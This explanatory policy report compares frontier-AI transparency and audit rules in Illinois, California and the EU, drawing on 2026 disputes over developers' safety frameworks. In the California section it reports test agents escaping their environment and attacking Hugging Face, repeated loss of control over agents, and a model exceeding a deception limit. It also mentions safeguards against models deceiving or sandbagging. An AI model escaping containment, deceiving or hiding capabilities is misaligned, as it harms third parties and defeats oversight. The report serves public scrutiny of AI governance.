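Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law itself, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, sets out how they are meant to work:

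1. Each year, a large frontier developer hires an outside auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the law required the developer to publish. To protect secrets, the developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises, and may forbid copying and restrict note-taking.
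3. The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, and the methods and evidence behind the audit.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency.

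The audit covers the section of the law with the redaction rules and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor could therefore check whether a redaction was necessary and whether a published summary matched the results behind it, which is nobody's routine job in California or New York.

A compliance auditor does not have to repeat any evaluation or judge whether the model is safe. The auditor may correctly find that a developer followed its own framework even if that framework requires little.

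The developer also decides what to redact from the audit report, but it must use the same grounds and give the same kind of explanation as for other documents. A bare finding of non-compliance would be hard to justify redacting as a trade secret, but the evidence for it might qualify. Even when the Attorney General asks for the report, the developer may send it with redactions, so the state need not receive a fuller copy than the public. However, the law exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some. The best check on excessive redaction may be the next year's auditor, who can compare the published report with the original, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

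Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so developers must publish them from that day. The duty to publish a framework starts a year later, on 1 January 2028. Although the law's text is clear on these dates, law firms' summaries of Illinois's dates differ, partly because the duties begin in stages. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 6 July 2026 as the date the governor signed the law, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

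The duty to hire auditors begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also explains. A company that first qualifies on 1 January 2029 would have until 1 April 2029 to start hiring them. The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see a report until 2028 or later.

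| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports due from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Format of evaluation summaries | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Machine-readable |
| Who outside the company has a right to the unredacted text | Nobody | Nobody | The auditor |
| Can an agency add publication duties? | No | Yes, by rule | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
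| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, with a redacted public report |

Because developers publish on their websites, the strictest state's rules will benefit readers everywhere. Anyone in California, for example, will be able to read an audit report that Illinois requires.

Illinois also lets a developer comply with the Act by meeting a federal standard that the state agency has designated. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting. To qualify in Illinois, the federal standard must include incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. The conditions do not mention publication, so a developer might argue that it can follow a federal standard with confidential audits and publish nothing under Illinois law. But the agency could refuse to designate such a standard, and a court might read "substantially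 equivalent" to include publication.

### Trade secrets and free speech in court

The right to redact trade secrets also makes these laws easier to defend in court. A company can argue that forced disclosure of a trade secret violates the Fifth Amendment by taking property without compensation, or the First by compelling speech. xAI has made both arguments against AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the lawsuit as calling that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". On 4 March 2026 a federal district court refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. The court accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets in theory, but described xAI's claims as too "generalized" and "abstract" to succeed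 as they stood, according to the order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). On free speech, the court treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less strict test than xAI wanted, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and as of July 2026 a ruling was expected later in the year, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026). If xAI wins on trade secrets, SB 53 should be safer than AB 2013, because developers can redact trade secrets from their safety reports. A win on compelled speech would be more dangerous for SB 53, because redaction does not address an objection to publishing a risk assessment at all.

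## California's first year: what developers published and what was disputed

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force during 2026, because the New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027. California therefore offers the first evidence of what developers publish once a law requires it. This evidence is limited. Developers post transparency reports on their own websites, so finding out whether the reports appeared on time requires checking each release.

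### Reports on seven releases

The table covers seven releases from 2026. "Unverified" marks a point that still needs checking against the developer's own documents.

| Release | Report | Out by release day? | Catastrophic-risk results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI), early February | System card | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update (Google), 12 February | None of its own; Google relied on its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro | No | No new ones |
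| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), about 19 February | Model card | Yes | Unverified |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | System card, April | Unverified | Yes, but no scores from the US government's tests |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), June | System card, June | Unverified | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | System card | Unverified | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | System card | Unverified | Yes |

SB 53 also requires developers to describe and justify their redactions. Whether any of these documents do this is unverified, so the table cannot show how much developers redact. It omits Meta and xAI because the dates and contents of their 2026 reports are also unverified.

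The seven releases are not a random sample. GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think are well documented because a watchdog group complained about them, which may make the record look worse than it is. The unusually full system cards for Astra and Mythos 5.1 make it look better.

### OpenAI's framework and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Under its Preparedness Framework, the rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, which should prevent the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. Doing so would have violated SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks.

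The accusation is based on OpenAI's own system card. Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards" but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It argues that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI believes GPT-5.3-Codex lacks this autonomy, and cites indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts. The company concedes that the framework's wording is ambiguous and that OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

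OpenAI needs to be right about both the wording and the model. Outsiders can judge the wording because the framework is public. No court has ruled on it, but Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that it did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found it clear.

The model's autonomy is harder to judge. The Midas Project notes that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to suspect that the new model is autonomous, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the autonomy that OpenAI had in mind. Without a definitive test, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof. OpenAI considers the safeguards unnecessary until somebody shows that the model is autonomous, while the Midas Project would require them until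 OpenAI shows that it isn't.

OpenAI could easily have avoided the dispute by amending its framework and publishing its reasons, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it explained its reading of the old wording in the system card. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

This is mainly a dispute about conduct. OpenAI's publications made it possible, because critics found the problem by comparing two documents the company had put online. They could also argue that the system card's introduction broke SB 53's ban on misleading statements. That would be hard to prove when the card also contains the correction, especially since the law has a good-faith defence.

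The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so outsiders could not tell whether the state was looking into the complaint.

### Google's evaluations of Gemini 3 Deep Think

The dispute involving Google concerns publication. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to conduct new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

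A score 2.7 times as high looks like a material increase. However, the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline, because a mode that spends longer on each problem can score higher with the same underlying model.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Gallagher doesn't mention any published results from these further evaluations.

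A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. If so, the public used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluations. The timing fits, but she reports no confirmation from Google.

If Google's second answer is accurate, the company kept the promise in its framework to evaluate the update but did not publish the results. SB 53 required Google to publish them in a transparency report by 12 February if Deep Think ran on a new frontier model. If it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, a report was due only if the update counted as a substantial modification under criteria that Google wrote itself.

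Only Google knows which model was running in Deep Think, so outsiders could not tell which model they should expect a report on. OpenAI made a similar scope argument for GPT-4.1 in 2025, but in that case outsiders knew that a new model existed.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it became law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, already one of the most detailed safety frameworks in the industry, set out what the company would do when a model reached a given capability. Originally, this included pausing development if the required safeguards were not ready.

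To comply with SB 53, Anthropic published a document separate from this policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The law therefore holds Anthropic to vague promises and leaves its detailed ones voluntary.

Gallagher includes no reply from Anthropic on this point, but there is a reasonable case for having two documents. A company that makes its most ambitious policy legally binding risks a penalty each time it falls short, and its lawyers might respond by weakening the policy. A separate compliance document lets the company keep promising more than the law requires.

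That defence became less convincing in February 2026, when Anthropic released version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. Keeping the policy outside the scope of SB 53 had not protected its strongest promise. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave a commercial reason, telling *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

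Nobody has shown that Anthropic broke SB 53 in this case. The dispute is about what conduct the law can enforce when a developer writes its own rules. As Gallagher notes, an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed its compliance framework would probably conclude that it had, because the framework requires so little.

Some people see the law's flexibility as an advantage. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best safety practices. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write the technical standards, but she does not think the companies bound by those standards should write them either.

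### Pressure on the results themselves

The old Responsible Scaling Policy also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, on the change to version 3.0. Karnofsky wrote that the old version had put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down, at great commercial cost, while its competitors kept going. Karnofsky does not believe the company made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

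His account is valuable because it comes from an insider, though he was also defending the decision to loosen the policy. If he is right, some information may be lost before any publication rule applies. Tests of dangerous capabilities rarely give a clear yes or no, so developers decide how hard to push the model, which human experts to compare it with and how to read a borderline score. If a "yes" would delay a release by months, they have a reason to make each of these choices in a way that favors "no". The published report could then be complete, on time and unredacted, but still too reassuring.

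The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has the same structure. OpenAI avoided a set of safeguards by concluding that its model lacked long-range autonomy, which it admits it cannot measure directly. The conclusion may be right, but readers need the evidence behind it to judge, and SB 53 requires developers to publish only a summary of that evidence.

A law that makes frameworks binding could increase this pressure, because crossing a threshold would then create legal duties as well as voluntary ones. A developer can reduce the pressure by attaching fewer consequences to its thresholds, and Gallagher's description of Anthropic's compliance framework fits that pattern.

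### What the AI Safety Index can measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest outside assessment from SB 53's first year. The Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, and seven experts then graded the companies. Risk assessment and information sharing are the domains most relevant to publication.

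| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

Eight of the nine companies got a higher grade for information sharing than for risk assessment, and Meta got the same grade for both. None of the ten information-sharing indicators directly measures whether a company published its safety evaluations, so the grades don't show that companies are more open about their tests than they are good at testing. The indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), whether it signed the EU Code of Practice and whether its leaders acknowledge extreme risks. A company also gets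 credit for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe.

The evaluations come under risk assessment instead. One of its six indicators measures how openly companies describe their elicitation. Others cover whether companies run dangerous-capability tests, and whether outsiders test models before release or review the company's own tests. The grade combines the quality of the testing with how much the company reveals about it, so a company that ran excellent tests but kept them secret could get the same F as one that ran none.

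The Institute acknowledges this problem. It relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies claim, and assumes that their official reports are truthful. Five companies also answered its survey, but xAI, which had taken part in the earlier editions, did not.

Grading by panel adds further uncertainty. Each expert gave a company one grade for a whole domain and chose how much weight to give each indicator, so two experts could give the same grade for different reasons. Not every expert graded every domain. The Institute averages the grades and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. One or two experts could account for a gap as small as the one between OpenAI's C and Anthropic's C+.

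The Institute chose experts without conflicts of interest, but some of them have taken public positions on AI regulation. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, is the founder and president of Encode, whose general counsel criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Her affiliation does not mean her grades were unfair, but the Institute warns that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments. Readers cannot check for such an effect when individual grades are secret.

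The trend is somewhat more informative. The previous edition came out in the winter of 2025, around when SB 53 took effect. Of the five large American developers, Meta's overall grade has since risen from D to D+, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's have stayed the same, OpenAI's has fallen from C+ to C and xAI's from D to F. These grades would be surprising if SB 53 had made companies much more open. But the Institute has since added indicators on military use and major incidents, and the overall grade covers much more than publication. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, five months after the law took effect.

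### Separating the law from existing habits

OpenAI and Anthropic published risk evaluations with their flagship models in 2025, before SB 53 applied. Their 2026 system cards are weak evidence of the law's effect, since both companies would probably have published something similar without it. A better test is whether Google, Meta and xAI, which did not publish such evaluations with their flagship models in 2025, now do.

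The evidence so far comes from two Google releases a week apart. Google published a model card with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out 22 days late in 2025. But it published no new evaluations with Deep Think. Google may also have improved for reasons other than SB 53. British parliamentarians had publicly criticized it over the earlier delay, and it may have changed its habits before the law took effect.

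The law's effect on safety frameworks is clearer. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework specifically to satisfy SB 53. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that regulation played a part, though it does not separate the effect of California's law from that of Europe's. The institute adds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

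SB 53 also changed how people argue about these documents. When xAI exceeded its own limit on deception in 2025, critics could only accuse it of breaking a promise. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and OpenAI defended its compliance. A company that has to defend its framework legally may follow it more carefully, but it may also write the next version more loosely.

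One of the year's most serious events involved models for which SB 53 requires no publication. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models when hundreds of AI agents, programs that act on their own to complete tasks, escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not deployed the models it was testing, so any reports SB 53 required on them would have gone to the state, not the public.

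OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July and later released technical reports on it, along with independent ones. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that on 16 September the company also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards openness when unsure how much an incident mattered. SB 53's publication duty does not explain these substantial disclosures. Hugging Face knew about the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Reuters also reports that AI companies have often disclosed other escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

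### California's investigation and lawsuit

The attack led to the state's first major legal action against a frontier developer over the safety of its testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

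The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, did not follow its own internal policies, and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

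The complaint's caption names two legal grounds: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the same two claims. The caption does not name SB 53, but the state could still use it to support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice. Whether the state makes that argument is unverified. Accounts of the suit by Reuters, the Associated Press and the *Los Angeles Times* do not mention SB 53.

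The older laws are probably easier to use than SB 53. Two of the allegations resemble breaches of SB 53's rules on following a framework and on misleading statements, but those rules cover only catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Public accounts of the Hugging Face attack describe nothing on that scale. To use SB 53, the state would have had to connect the attack to those larger dangers and overcome the good-faith defence.

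They also give a court more remedies. California is seeking injunctions that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. The civil penalties are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. With two named defendants, each would have to commit 200 violations for the total to equal SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

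OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out. Company spokesperson Drew Pusateri says in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it. No court had ruled on any of the allegations as of mid-November.

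The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the state's account is accurate, even an authority with the power to demand documents had trouble getting unredacted ones. He might have the same trouble with redacted safety reports, which SB 53 gives him no specific right to see in full.

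SB 53 gives private groups no right to sue over violations of its publication duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, have instead drafted a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law.

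The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on what the companies have disclosed about their own risks. It cites a document that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in November. In it, the nonprofits write, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. Anthropic published this frank warning because companies that sell shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, not because of SB 53.

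### The unfinished work of verification

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should implement SB 53. It treats the law mainly as a way of gathering evidence. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they regulate too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by trusting companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

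The study identifies early choices that will shape California's system for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The level of detail matters most for publication because readers need something to compare a company's results with, and a framework like the one Gallagher attributes to Anthropic gives them very little.

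Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They want California to build on it by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

The checking they describe is the weakest part of the current law, because SB 53 does not assign anyone to do it routinely. Such a system produces evidence only if companies volunteer it, or if somebody notices a problem and the state has the means to pursue the matter.

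The study discloses that several contributors moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome after doing the work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries on internal use. These job changes show how few people specialize in this subject and how easily they move between the companies and the government.

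California has begun to add some of the missing outside checks on AI. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November he recommended that the state also set baseline safety standards and require companies to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. He also recommended requiring companies to report more incidents and allowing the state to order them to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

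These proposals address the complaint that developers write their own rules and check their own work. The main recommendations cover testing, incident reporting and emergency powers, but do not include a duty to publish the independent testers' results, so the public would not necessarily get more information.

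## The European Union: full reports to the regulator, summaries to the public

California makes large developers publish summaries of their evaluations but gives state officials no specific right to see the full text. A developer that signs the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives a full Model Report to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer publishes a summary only under certain conditions.

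The Code is a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act places safety duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. A model is presumed to carry this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and there is no revenue test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among these models. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

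The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns them into specific steps. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of that chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways.

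| | Model Report to the AI Office | Summary for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All that help explain the model's systemic risks | A high-level description |
| Test methods and human baselines | Required | Not required |
| Samples of the model's output | At least five per relevant evaluation | Not required |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Anything that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
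| Due date | Release day, or up to 15 business days later | None |
| "Similarly safe or safer" models | Report still due, with reasons for the claim | No summary due |

### What the AI Office receives

For each relevant evaluation, a signatory must describe the tasks, how it ran and scored them, and how it tried to draw out the model's capabilities. It must compare the scores with human baselines where these exist, and across model versions and test settings. These requirements cover most of the checklist that McCaslin and colleagues drew up for readers of published evaluations. The Model Report must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have fully drawn out its capabilities. This is close to the pre- and post-mitigation comparison that Bowen and colleagues found missing from most public reports.

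The developer must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so it cannot pick only flattering ones. An official reading them might notice that a model failed a task because it refused or because the test software broke. But if one output in ten shows such a problem, five random samples have only a 41% chance of including one. An official would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, though it may need to suspect a problem first.

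In the Model Report, the developer must also justify its decision to release the model, describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and include any reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the Code requires an independent external evaluation unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. A developer that skips the evaluation must explain why in the report.

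Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. The Code allows redactions in a Model Report only when national security laws that apply to the signatory require them. American developers could therefore have to withhold some results from the AI Office, such as those from classified tests by the US government.

### Deadlines and updates

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the day it releases the model. The signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The interim report must give the reasons for releasing the model but need not include the evaluation results, so the AI Office may have the signatory's conclusion for about three weeks without the evidence for it.

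The Code is more specific about updates than California's law. A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One example is a material change in capabilities from further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the signatory deliberately changes a model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace the current one within a month.

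Google, which signed the Code, defended itself in the Deep Think dispute by saying that the underlying model had not changed. That would not settle the matter under the Code, because a reasoning mode that uses more computing power can still require an update. Google may have sent one to the AI Office, but the critics who questioned the company in February had no way to find out.

### When the public gets a summary

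Signatories promise to publish a summary of each Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The "if" makes publication conditional, and "insofar as" limits how much the summary has to contain. The Code's glossary does not define "necessary", and the measure does not specify who decides what is necessary. In practice the developer decides first because it controls its own website. The AI Office can disagree, but only if it looks into the question.

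A developer could argue for a narrow reading of the publication requirement, on the grounds that the AI Office already has the full report and outside evaluators may have tested the model, so nobody else needs the results to assess the risk. If that argument is right, giving the AI Office a better report weakens the case for publication.

There is also a good argument for a broad reading. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and outside readers can help with both, as the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 did. Companies that build products on a model also need to know its risks to guard against them. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance, since the Code says signatories should read it together with such guidance. The chapter's chairs also urged the Commission, in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu,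 to review and update the chapter regularly.

Even on the broad reading, the only purpose for publication that counts under the condition is assessing or mitigating a systemic risk. Comparing companies or checking the regulator's work would count only if it served that purpose.

When a summary is necessary, the developer may remove material to protect its safeguards or sensitive commercial information. These grounds are narrower than California's. But unlike California's law, the Code does not require the developer to tell readers that anything is missing. The removals also have no end date. The Code's advantage over California's law is that the AI Office has the full text and could spot an unjustified removal.

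It is unverified whether any signatory has published a document specifically as its summary under this measure. Outsiders would have trouble counting such summaries, because an ordinary system card could serve as one and the Code does not require developers to label it. A developer also doesn't have to announce that it has decided a summary is unnecessary, and because there is no deadline, nobody can tell when a summary is late.

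### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A developer does not have to publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause large-scale harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
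3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

This exemption is sensible for a family of similar models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, a second full set of documents on Sonnet would add little.

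The Code's exemption is also better designed than the one OpenAI claimed in 2025, when it argued that GPT-4.1 needed no system card. Lower capability alone does not qualify a model for the Code's exemption, because the third condition also covers safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues found can be weaker in an older model.

The choice of reference model is a weaker point. A reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. GPT-4.1 qualifies by its release date alone. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, but with an old model, the developer may lack such grounds only because nobody tested it thoroughly.

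Small increases in capability could also accumulate. The criteria do not explicitly prevent an exempt model from becoming the reference for the next one, as long as it has undergone the full assessment and the AI Office has its report. A developer could release several models in a row, each slightly more capable than the last, without publishing a summary for any of them. The AI Office would have reports on all of them and could object.

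The developer decides whether a model qualifies and must substantiate the claim in the Model Report. The AI Office can review the claim, but the Code does not require approval in advance. Only the regulator sees the developer's reasons, and the public may not know that the developer has made the claim.

Besides the public summary, the exemption removes the requirement for an external evaluation and the duty to give outside researchers free access to the model after release. A model exempted by mistake could therefore reach the market with no public summary and no independent tester to notice the error.

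A model can be similarly safe for one risk, such as biological weapons, but not for another, such as cyberattacks. The Code's exception to six-monthly updates applies only when the model is similarly safe for every systemic risk the developer has identified. The exemption from publishing a summary does not repeat this requirement. Its purpose suggests that the same rule applies, but a developer could argue otherwise.

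### Leaving the systemic-risk category

The AI Act has its own exception. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, it may attach arguments that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. For instance, it might argue that it trained the model inefficiently and that the model performs no better than much smaller ones.

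The company has to substantiate its arguments, and the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts them, the Act's systemic-risk duties do not apply to the model, and neither do the Code's rules on Model Reports and summaries. Of the AI rules covered so far, this is the closest to a waiver in the strict sense, because the company applies in writing and an authority decides.

The public sees little of this process. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list does not show why a model is missing from it. The company may have won its argument, failed to notify the Commission or used less computing power than outsiders thought. It is unverified how many companies have made such arguments and how many have succeeded.

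Meta declined to sign the Code, but it still has to evaluate its models, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 55, a company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission that it meets these duties by other adequate means, unless it follows a recognized European standard. It must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and hand it over on request. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office expects companies to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

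But neither Article 55 nor the documentation rules require Meta to publish any safety results. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but only the Code calls for a public summary of safety evaluations. Because the Code is voluntary, this commitment is also hard to enforce against signatories. If a signatory wrongly publishes nothing, the Commission might doubt its compliance more generally, but it probably could not fine the company for the missing summary alone.

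### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, 3% is $600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

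The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August, which fell on the weekend when Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about enforcement on LinkedIn.

Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

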